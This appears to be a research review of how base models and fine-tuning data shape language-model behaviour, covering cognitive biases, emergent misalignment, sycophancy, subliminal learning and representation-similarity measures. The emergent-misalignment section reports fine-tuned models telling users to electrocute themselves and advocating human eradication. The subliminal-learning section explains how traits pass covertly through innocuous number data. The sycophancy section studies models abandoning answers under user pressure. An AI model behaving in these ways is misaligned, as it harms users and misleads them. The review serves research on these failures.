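The framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision, depends on the base model. The base effect is 0.38, about 4.5 times its standard error, and the dataset effect is 0.04. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, depends on the instruction dataset, with a dataset effect of 0.24 and a base effect close to zero.

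Mental accounting means treating money differently depending on an arbitrary category. Using Tulu-2 instead of Flan lowers the mental accounting score by 0.35 in OLMo and raises it by 0.10 in T5. The difference between these two effects is about 2.5 times its standard error, but among 32 biases, one difference this large could easily arise by chance.

The random seed also affected the scores. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2, which differed only in their seed, scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias. Averaged over all biases, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the pairing of model and dataset. Itzhak and colleagues treat any score within 0.088 of zero as neutral, so a typical change of seed can move a score in or out of that range. They describe the variation as modest, and slightly larger than the variation in scores on MMLU, a benchmark of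 academic knowledge.

Their tables list the scores of every seed, so the total variation among the twelve new models can be divided in the same way as in PERMANOVA:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20% |
| Instruction dataset | 13% |
| Interaction | 11% |
| Seeds | 56% |

Seed noise also adds about 7 percentage points to each of the first three rows. Subtracting this noise leaves about 13 points for the base model, 6 for the dataset and 4 for the interaction. The base model's effect is therefore roughly twice the dataset's, but much of the variation comes from neither.

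The gap between the base model's share and the dataset's share also depends on a few biases. Without the certainty effect and belief bias, the shares are 17% for the base model and 14% for the dataset. Without negativity bias, they are 23% and 10%. The base model has the larger effect on only slightly more than half of the biases.

The base model had the largest consistent effect on average, but a single fine-tuned model's scores depended heavily on chance. Itzhak and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write on their project page that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" a model's bias pattern.

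### What differs between the base models

OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size, tokenizer and architecture as well as pretraining data. OLMo generates text from left to right with a single network, while T5 has one part that processes the input and another that generates the output. Any of these differences could have produced the base effect.

The fine-tuning also differed between the models, because Itzhak and colleagues kept most of each model's original training settings. They trained OLMo for about 5,500 steps with 128 examples per step, and T5 for about 16,000 steps with 64. Each dataset has about 350,000 examples, so this is roughly two passes for OLMo and three for T5. Some of the apparent effect of pretraining could therefore come from these differences in fine-tuning.

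The result also depends on how much the chosen base models and datasets differ. OLMo and T5 are very different base models, whereas Flan and Tulu-2 are both general-purpose instruction datasets, and neither was designed to change cognitive biases. Using two similar base models and two sharply contrasting datasets could have reversed the ranking of the two factors.

Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two datasets and two base models, which had different architectures. To check whether their result held more widely, they analysed six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset.

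This replication addresses part of the objection, because the two base models are similar in size and architecture. But all three Mistral models came from one group, DICE, and none of the Llama models did, so any difference between the bases could also come from who trained the models. And with only three models per base model, even a perfect separation could not give a p-value below 0.10.

### Whether the fine-tuning was strong enough

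Itzhak and colleagues trained LoRA adapters instead of all the weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. To check that this was adequate, they measured how much their models improved on MMLU over the base models. The gain was at least 85% of that achieved by the released models fine-tuned from the same base models.

The new models reproduced the released models' biases less closely. Before fine-tuning, T5 scored −0.03 on belief bias. The released Flan-T5 scored 0.50, but the three new models trained on the smaller Flan averaged 0.10. On status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, Flan-T5 scored 0.86 and the new models averaged 0.19. Across all biases, the new models' average scores correlated with the released models' scores at 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo.

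Some of this difference may be due to chance, since each released model is a single training run. But it may also mean the experiment used too weak a form of fine-tuning, which would make the dataset effect look too small.

Research on LoRA gives some reason to suspect this. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA preserves more of a base model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning does. After instruction tuning on programming, models with rank-64 adapters scored 0.509 on tests of those abilities, compared with 0.414 for fully fine-tuned models. For mathematics, the difference almost disappeared at rank 256. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), which Itzhak and colleagues cite to support their use of high-rank adapters, also found that LoRA usually forgets less, though it forgot more in some settings.

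Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, however, describes LoRA and full fine-tuning as performing equally well on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. But models that perform equally well on a new task may still differ in how much they retain of the old one. The best evidence against this objection is that the Llama and Mistral models still grouped by base model, even though they were all fully fine-tuned.

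### Did fine-tuning reveal the biases or create them?

Itzhak and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model hidden tendencies, which fine-tuning then reveals. The belief bias scores fit this account. Both base models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the OLMo models averaged −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while the T5 models averaged 0.08 and 0.10 respectively.

Alternatively, OLMo might have had no such tendency and instead learned differently from the same examples because of its architecture or training settings. A crossed design shows that the final score depends on the base model, but not whether the bias was there before instruction tuning.

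One way to look for an existing tendency is to compare a fine-tuned model's answers with its base model's. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this with the 7B version of Olmo 3 in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations. They called a preference deep if the model kept giving the same answer, and shallow if it did so only with the original wording.

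Deep preferences affected 9.8% of the 4,442 questions before instruction tuning and 10.8% after. Shallow preferences rose from 8.0% to 25.0%. Among the fine-tuned model's strongest and most stable preferences, 62.3% matched the base model's favourite answer, compared with 20.7% among the least stable. This supports the idea that stable preferences often come from pretraining, although more than a third of the most stable ones had changed. The study followed only one base model through one training process, so its results can't be used to compare the effects of different base models and datasets.

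Biases that depend on hints in the prompt look different. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that pretrained models almost never followed such hints. A corresponding direction was already present in their activations, but later training made it three to five times stronger and able to affect the answers. Pretraining and later training both seem necessary for these biases, so attributing them to one stage may not be useful.

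Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found a clear dataset effect in another crossed design. In *Value Drifts*, they fully fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models on either WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, and then measured the models' stances on contested topics. On immigration, WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral stance by 0.38 in the 3B Llama model, while Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and moved the model towards support instead. WildChat also made the other models more neutral. These results may differ from those of Itzhak and colleagues because of the behaviour measured, the datasets or the use of full fine-tuning.

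### A better design

A stronger experiment would use several base models with the same architecture, tokenizer and size, each pretrained on a different corpus. The researchers would fine-tune each model on several datasets at several strengths, for example with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. They would also need more than one pretraining run per corpus to distinguish the effect of the corpus from that of the pretraining seed, which Itzhak and colleagues did not vary.

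Fine-tuning at different strengths matters because the dataset effect depends on the amount of training. It is zero with no fine-tuning, and with enough it might exceed the effect of the base model. A curve would show how the relative size of the two effects changes with training, which is more informative than a single ranking.

Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora, but rejected it as too costly. Suitable models now exist, at least at small sizes. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, up to one billion weights, and released them all. The largest models have three complete runs per corpus. Combining six of these corpora with three pretraining runs per corpus, four fine-tuning datasets, three fine-tuning strengths and two fine-tuning seeds would give 432 models without any new pretraining.

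The corpora need to be chosen with some care because some of the DataDecide corpora already contain Flan, so a base model could have seen the fine-tuning data during pretraining. Magnusson and colleagues made a version of one corpus with Flan removed, and comparing models trained with and without it would directly test how much this overlap matters.

Small models may also struggle with the bias tests. When Malberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, it failed to choose an option in 33% of cases. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities a model gives to each option, or study a simpler behaviour. The noise between pretraining runs can also be considerable. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points for some corpora. *PolyPythias* (2025) offers ten runs at each of five smaller sizes, and found that training was mostly consistent across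 seeds, with some outliers.

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, carried out about half of this design. They pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then fine-tuned them all on a single dataset, Tulu-2. Across the mixtures, the average correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning was 0.59 for models with one billion weights and 0.49 for models with 240 million, so differences from pretraining partly survived. The experiment cannot show how large the effect of changing the fine-tuning dataset would have been.

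If training every combination takes too much compute, researchers can train a carefully chosen subset. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studied five changes to a small language model, each either on or off. It tested 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds each. With these 16, researchers can separate the effects of the five changes and all their pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more changes are small.

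It would also help to continue training after the first round of fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of one partly trained model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical instruction tuning, the versions scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. All six then received the same further training on preference data. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the version whose pretraining ended on ordinary web pages, and by 24.0 points in the version whose pretraining ended on safety-related text. A map made right after instruction tuning could have placed these two models very close together.

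## Behaviours shaped by fine-tuning data or by data and base model together

In the crossed experiment on cognitive biases, the base model had a larger average effect than the instruction data. Their relative effects differ for other behaviours, including emergent misalignment, sycophancy and subliminal learning.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated human eradication. Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow task.

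The fine-tuning data are clearly a cause, because the misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code instead. But the same data affect some base models much more than others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the GPT-4o result and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

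With both seeds, only two of the 12 models scored significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The gaps were 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.0 and 1.2 points for Qwen3-235B. Three other models showed the effect with only one seed. By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice scored worse. Part of this difference may come from the test, since many of its sentences concern harm and safety, topics close to bad medical advice.

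Larger models were more susceptible to fine-tuning on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that this fine-tuning lowered alignment in four large models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. But size is hard to separate from family here, because the only two open models consistently affected both have more than 200 billion weights and come from different developers.

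Domingues and colleagues ran a fuller crossed design, with eight base models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, with prompts outside the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The base models ranked similarly across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.80, so susceptibility seems to be partly a property of the base model. The dataset also mattered, since training on sycophantic answers shifted behaviour more than twice as much as training on incorrect financial advice.

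Model family predicted susceptibility poorly. The three Qwen models scored 0.236, 0.197 and 0.001, and the three Gemma models scored 0.220, 0.217 and 0.079. The family averages differ by less than 0.03, far less than the scores within each family. Size did not predict the score either, although none of these models had more than 70 billion weights.

Domingues and colleagues trained each pairing of base model and dataset only once, so they cannot separate an interaction between the two from random variation between training runs. They also suspect that their LoRA adapters had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because the adapters left an important part of its unusual architecture unchanged. Its near-zero score may therefore reflect weak fine-tuning rather than resistance to bad data.

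#### Traces of the base model in single questions

A fine-tuned model misbehaves more on some questions than on others, and the pattern reflects both the base model and the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned versions of two Qwen2.5-32B models with the pretrained model they derive from. They scored the harmlessness of each model's answers to 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark. In both sets, the pretrained and misaligned models' scores correlated at about 0.3 on average, so the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores.

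Activations were more informative. Zhang and colleagues recorded each question's activations before the narrow fine-tuning, measured them along 150 random directions, and fitted a simple regression to predict the later harmlessness score. The regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation on held-out questions. But fine-tuning one model on different datasets produced different scores on the same questions, so the data must matter as well.

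This evidence for a trace of the base model is incomplete. Some questions are likely to get harmful answers from any model, and activations contain information about a question's subject, so activations from a Llama model might predict the Qwen scores just as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar control for the first comparison, using a pretrained model from another family, but they have not run it.

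In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the base model and the training data together to predict harmful answers. They measured how far each question's activations in the base model were from the average activations of the training prompts. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 pairings of base model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures overstate how well the method predicts answers to single questions, because they averaged up to 20 questions together and reported the best layer for each pairing.

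The form of the data mattered as well as the content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and statements of taste as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Both conversions reduced misalignment, by about half on average.

The best causal evidence about pretraining comes from a toy setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the amount of misaligned behaviour in small models' pretraining data, then gave the models the same narrow fine-tuning. On the harder of two tasks, the misbehaviour seemed to spread to other areas only if the pretraining data had included it. It is unknown whether this holds for models trained on ordinary language.

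#### What a map would miss

A map based on average answers could easily miss emergent misalignment. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues chose in advance. If a model gives a harmful answer 6% of the time and otherwise answers as before, its average vector for a question moves 6% of the way from the usual answer to the harmful one. The differences between base models would probably be much larger, so the insecure-code model would lie beside the secure-code model with the same base.

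Subtracting the base model would make the effect of fine-tuning easier to see, but would not necessarily group misaligned models together, because two models can become misaligned through unrelated changes. Li and colleagues extracted from each misaligned model a direction in its activations that can raise or lower its misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from the versions trained on medical advice and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from the versions trained on medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

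Researchers need to measure the rate of harmful answers directly and compare it with the rate in a model trained on harmless data of the same kind. One overall rate is not enough, because models with the same rate can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight best-known questions. The typical pair differed by 0.28 in at least one of the eight behaviours, four times the difference expected from the choice of test items.

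### Sycophancy

How much a model gives in to users and which questions it gives in on can have different origins. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated the two by testing 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3 models and its Tülu-3 models, which start from Meta's Llama 3.1.

Each of their 240 main test items is a short account of something a person did, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first answer ("wrong" or "acceptable") themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then states the opposite opinion, questions the answer without giving an opinion, or makes a neutral remark. The researchers read off the probability that the model's second verdict differs from the first.

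The amount of yielding is

S = P(change after an opposing opinion) − P(change after a neutral remark)

averaged over both planted answers and all items. The neutral remark is essential, because weakly trained models often drop the planted answer without any pressure. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, they did so 46% of the time.

#### How much a model yields

In most lineages, yielding appeared before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of a late pretraining stage, when the developers added data that contained instructions. Post-training then changed S by about 0.15 or less, making the Instruct version less likely to abandon its answer and the Think version, which is trained to reason at length, more likely to. In Apertus 8B, however, S stayed low through pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during instruction tuning.

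The OLMo-3 result makes it harder to attribute sycophancy to either pretraining or fine-tuning data. Sycophancy rose during pretraining, but the rise coincided with the use of instruction data, which developers usually save for fine-tuning. Several things changed at that point, so Huang and Cai do not claim that the instruction data caused the rise.

Their results also seem to conflict with *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, which found that pretrained models almost never followed hints. This may be because the tests differ. Huang and Cai planted an answer that the model had not chosen and measured small changes in probability.

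#### Which questions it yields on

Huang and Cai then asked how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which items a released model yields on. They made one prediction from the checkpoint's behaviour without pressure, and another that also used its response to pressure on each item. Their measure is the share of the remaining error that the extra information removes:

I = 1 − (error with both) / (error without the pressure results)

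Pretraining checkpoints of the OLMo-3 7B models scored at most 0.15. After supervised fine-tuning, the Think version scored 0.89 and the Instruct version scored 0.53. After preference training, they scored 0.91 and 0.92.

For Tülu-3 8B, its own checkpoint from preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while a sibling (a model another team made from the same Llama base) removed 19%. Two siblings can react very differently to the same item. On the peanut cookies item, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct.

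The base model also matters, and how much carries over from it depends on the kind of post-training. For the OLMo-3 32B models, adding the base model's activations to the prediction removed a further 17% to 18% of the error. In five OLMo-3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, without supervised fine-tuning, using only the base model's response to pressure removed 33% to 94% of the error.

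The study does not establish that fine-tuning data determine which questions a model yields on. A model's preference-training checkpoint is its direct ancestor and already contains the effects of the random seed. Two training runs on identical data might also produce models that yield on different questions. Huang and Cai had no repeated runs to check this, and seeds accounted for more than half of the variation in the cognitive-bias experiment.

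#### Equal amounts, different items

A map could put two equally sycophantic models far apart. Suppose models A and B each yield on 60 of the 240 items, independently of each other, so that they share about 15. Model C yields on only 30 items, all of which are among A's 60. If each model is represented by a vector with one entry per item, 1 for yielding and 0 for not yielding, the distance from A to B is about √90, or 9.5, and the distance from A to C is √30, or 5.5. A is therefore closer to C, which is half as sycophantic, than to B, which is equally sycophantic.

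A plot of average yielding has the opposite problem, because it would put A and B at the same point. A map based on ordinary questions might show neither difference, since nobody pushes back on the model's answers to them.

Researchers can measure how sycophantic a model is from its average across items, but they need results for individual items to find its weak points. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of items on which Tülu-3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. A list based on the model's own earlier checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list based on a sibling model and 20% expected by chance.

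### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe and repeat the main experiment:

1. Tell a model that it loves owls. This prompted model is the teacher.
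2. Have the teacher write thousands of number sequences, and remove any that refer to the trait.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student names owls far more often than it did before training. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this increase mostly did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models.

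Their explanation depends on shared starting weights, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the student has the original weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount δ. On the number prompts, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

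s = η Jᵀ J δ

The dot product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It may also pick up the weight changes that made the teacher prefer owls. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's includes every other difference between the two base models, and the argument no longer works.

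#### Why neither factor has an effect of its own

Suppose researchers make one owl-loving teacher from base model A and another from base model B, then train students from both bases on both sets of numbers. In an idealised case, the share of students' answers that name owls might be:

| | Numbers from A's teacher | Numbers from B's teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student from A | 60% | 10% |
| Student from B | 10% | 60% |

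Students from A and students from B both average 35%, and so do the students trained on each set of numbers. The base effect and the dataset effect are therefore both zero, but the interaction is 100 percentage points: (60 − 10) − (10 − 60). With three identical seeds per pairing and the owl rate as the only measurement, both labels have a silhouette score of −0.17. The models form two clear groups according to whether student and teacher match.

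In this case, model family and data each matter only in combination with the other. Researchers could miss this if they used only A's teacher and compared its numbers with ordinary ones. They might find 60% in one pairing and 10% in the other three. Averaging would then give a base effect and a dataset effect of 25 points each, even though neither the base nor the numbers can produce the preference alone.

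#### Replications and exceptions

Blank and colleagues reproduced the effect within Qwen2.5 7B and within Gemma 3 4B, and found that it depends on the trait. Among 16 animals, those that could be made the model's favourite by adding a fixed vector to its activations were usually the ones for which the preference transferred.

Abilities can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base by 16.8 percentage points. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

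*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this is too strong. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did. These are the results for the small Pythia models:

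| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is far above chance, so transfer does not require a shared base model, though it is much weaker without one. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. The largest effects between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

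The advantage of a matching base largely disappeared when the students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its written numbers. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, the student acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher that shared its base. The full probabilities include those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of this training that used only the most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply. The interaction between base model and data therefore seems strongest when the data contain no open sign of the trait.

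Teacher and student also contribute separately. For each of several Pythia models, Tang and colleagues paired 13 checkpoints with one another. The product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the two checkpoints were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. This product is an interaction on the original scale, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum, with no interaction apart from the correction. The size of an interaction therefore depends partly on the scale researchers choose.

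Tang and colleagues also report that some released PolyPythias models had the same initial weights when they were supposed to have different ones, so the team had to train replacements. Anyone using that collection to study the effect of initial weights should first check that the weights differ.

#### What a map of the students would show

A map based on ordinary answers would probably place the student model that prefers owls beside a control student trained on neutral numbers. Both students share a base model and have learned to write number sequences, and few probe prompts are about animals. Colouring the points by subject of the training data would not distinguish them, because both datasets consist of numbers.

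Subtracting the base model's activations would reveal more. Blank and colleagues found that training moved a student's activations in much the same direction as the owl prompt had moved the teacher's, while the cosine similarity for control students was only about 0.1. The student could therefore appear near its teacher on a map of these differences, at least with number prompts like those in the experiment.

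That position would still not show whether the student prefers owls. When Blank and colleagues replaced the owl prompt with a random vector added to the teacher's activations, students learned to imitate that shift too, although it matched no recognisable trait. To test whether the preference transferred, researchers have to ask the student about animals and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on neutral numbers.

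## Representation-similarity measures compared with model vectors

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks usually compare models with representation-similarity measures. These take two models' activations on the same inputs and return one number for how similar those activations are. They work even when the models come from different developers and have layers of different widths, whereas Delta Activations can't compare such models. This is possible because the measures are designed to ignore some differences between models, including some that affect behaviour.

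### How the measures work

To compare two models, a researcher gives them the same n prompts and picks one layer from each. The first model's activations form a table X, with a row for each prompt and a column for each hidden unit, and the second model's activations form a table Y in the same way. Each row corresponds to the same prompt in both tables, but the columns have no such correspondence, because unit 7 in a Llama model has no particular relation to unit 7 in a Qwen model.

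Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem by comparing distances between prompts. The researcher computes the distance between each pair of rows in X, does the same for Y, and compares the two tables of distances. The traditional score is the rank correlation between the tables, according to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021). The method comes from neuroscience, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes using it to test computer models against measured brain activity. The Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy also compares tables of distances, but it doesn't use the fact that each row of X corresponds to a row of Y.

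Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. The researcher first subtracts each unit's average over the prompts. The linear version is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of one model's activations for every pair of prompts, and YYᵀ contains the same for the other model. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two matrices when each is flattened into a vector, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

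Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly over the prompts. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to get the score. One variant, SVCCA, first drops the directions in which activations vary least, and another, PWCCA, gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the activations.

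Procrustes distance rotates one set of points until it fits the other as well as possible:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖_F

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection. If one layer is narrower, the researcher can fill the missing columns with zeros.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only each prompt's nearest neighbours. For each prompt, the researcher lists the k prompts with the most similar activations in each model. If k is 10 and seven prompts appear in both lists, the score for that prompt is 0.7. The overall score is the average over all prompts.

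| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores stretching along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only if both tables are first scaled to the same size | No |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No |

A useful measure has to ignore rotation and reflection, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary and reordering them is a special case of rotating or reflecting the points. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that also ignores stretching gives the same score to all representations once the layer has at least as many units as there are prompts. CCA ignores stretching, so with 4,096 units and 1,000 prompts it would generally rate any two models as identical.

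"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested similarity measures on ten image networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The test checked whether each layer's most similar layer in another network was the one in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the CCA-based measures. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, where every measure did reasonably well. Because the test matches layers, it doesn't show that CKA is good at telling whole models apart.

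### From pair scores to a map

A model vector gives each model its own coordinates, whereas a representation-similarity measure gives a score for each pair of models, and usually for each pair of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, so researchers often report only the best match or one chosen layer.

A researcher can still map the models by converting the similarity scores to distances and applying multidimensional scaling. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) did this with CKA and SVCCA for small recurrent networks trained on three tasks. The networks clustered by architecture on both kinds of map.

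Using 1 − CKA as the distance between models can produce inconsistent distances. Suppose model A's activations reflect only the topic of a prompt, model C's reflect only its tone, and model B's reflect both equally. B has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the other models, while A and C have a CKA of 0 with each other. The distances are therefore 0.29 from A to B, 0.29 from B to C, and 1 from A to C. The route from A to C through B totals 0.58, which is shorter than the direct distance and so violates the triangle inequality. A clustering algorithm might group all three models because A and C are both close to B, even though A and C have no measured similarity.

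Williams and colleagues show that the usual measures based on CCA, RSA and CKA all have this flaw, and that they can be repaired. For CKA, the repair is to use the angle instead of its cosine. The angles in the example are 45°, 45° and 90°, so going through B is no longer shorter than going directly. They also found that points in ordinary space can reproduce distances of this kind with little distortion. Each network then has coordinates that researchers can use for regression or clustering, like any other model vector. They demonstrated this on a database of 432,000 image-network designs and on recordings from the mouse brain.

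Unlike Delta Activations vectors, however, these coordinates depend on the collection, because they come from the distances between its members.

### Identical activations, opposite answers

Two models that answer yes or no can compute the same hidden state h for every question and still give opposite answers. This happens if one says yes when w · h is positive, where w is the list of weights in its output layer, and the other uses −w instead.

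The two models disagree on every question, yet the CKA between their hidden states is 1, and every other measure in the table also gives a perfect match. Applying CKA to the output scores doesn't distinguish them either, because the second model's scores are the first model's multiplied by −1, a reflection that CKA ignores. Delta Activations would also fail to detect the difference if both models had the same base, because it is computed from the last hidden layer. A model vector built from written answers would distinguish them.

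Models with similar activations can reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The models' activations were most alike in the layers before they reached an answer, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the models represent their inputs similarly but process them differently.

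The reverse can also happen. Kornblith and colleagues note that if a layer's activations X become XA, and the next layer's weights W become A⁻¹W, the output stays the same:

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW

Suppose a layer's activations vary equally in 100 directions, and model A stretches one of them tenfold. The next layer undoes the stretch, so the two models give identical answers. But CKA between their activations is only about 0.20, because the stretched direction dominates A's activations. A low CKA score therefore doesn't prove that two models behave differently. Because models can give the same answers with different activations, the growing similarity that Qiao and colleagues found between different developers' outputs doesn't show that the models are becoming alike internally, as they acknowledge.

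CKA also cannot detect a constant shift in activations, which matters for fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector to a layer's activations on every prompt. CKA subtracts each unit's average, which removes the added vector, so the CKA between the fine-tuned model and its base is 1 at that layer. Delta Activations does record this shift.

Such shifts can change behaviour. In the subliminal-learning experiments, adding a fixed vector to a model's activations was enough, for some animals, to make that animal the model's favourite. The readable traces of narrow fine-tuning were also average differences in activations. Someone using only CKA could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning data did to a model.

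### When the scores mislead

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 99, and each has a second direction with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to the other model's. Their CKA is then 0.9999. If the second direction determined whether a model refuses a request, the two models could refuse different requests and CKA would barely reflect it. CCA weights both directions equally, so its average squared correlation is 0.5.

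A single unusual prompt can make unrelated models look alike. Suppose one prompt causes extreme activations in both models, creating a shared direction with a variance of 100. Each model also has 50 other directions, each with a variance of 1, that are unrelated to the other model's. CKA is then 0.995, but it would be close to zero without that prompt. RSA with rank correlation and mutual nearest neighbours are much less sensitive to such a prompt, since one prompt among 1,000 affects only 0.2% of the distances.

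The width of the layers also affects CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated activations get a positive score, which grows with the ratio of hidden units to prompts. If activations vary equally in all d directions, the expected score for two unrelated models is roughly

d / (n + d)

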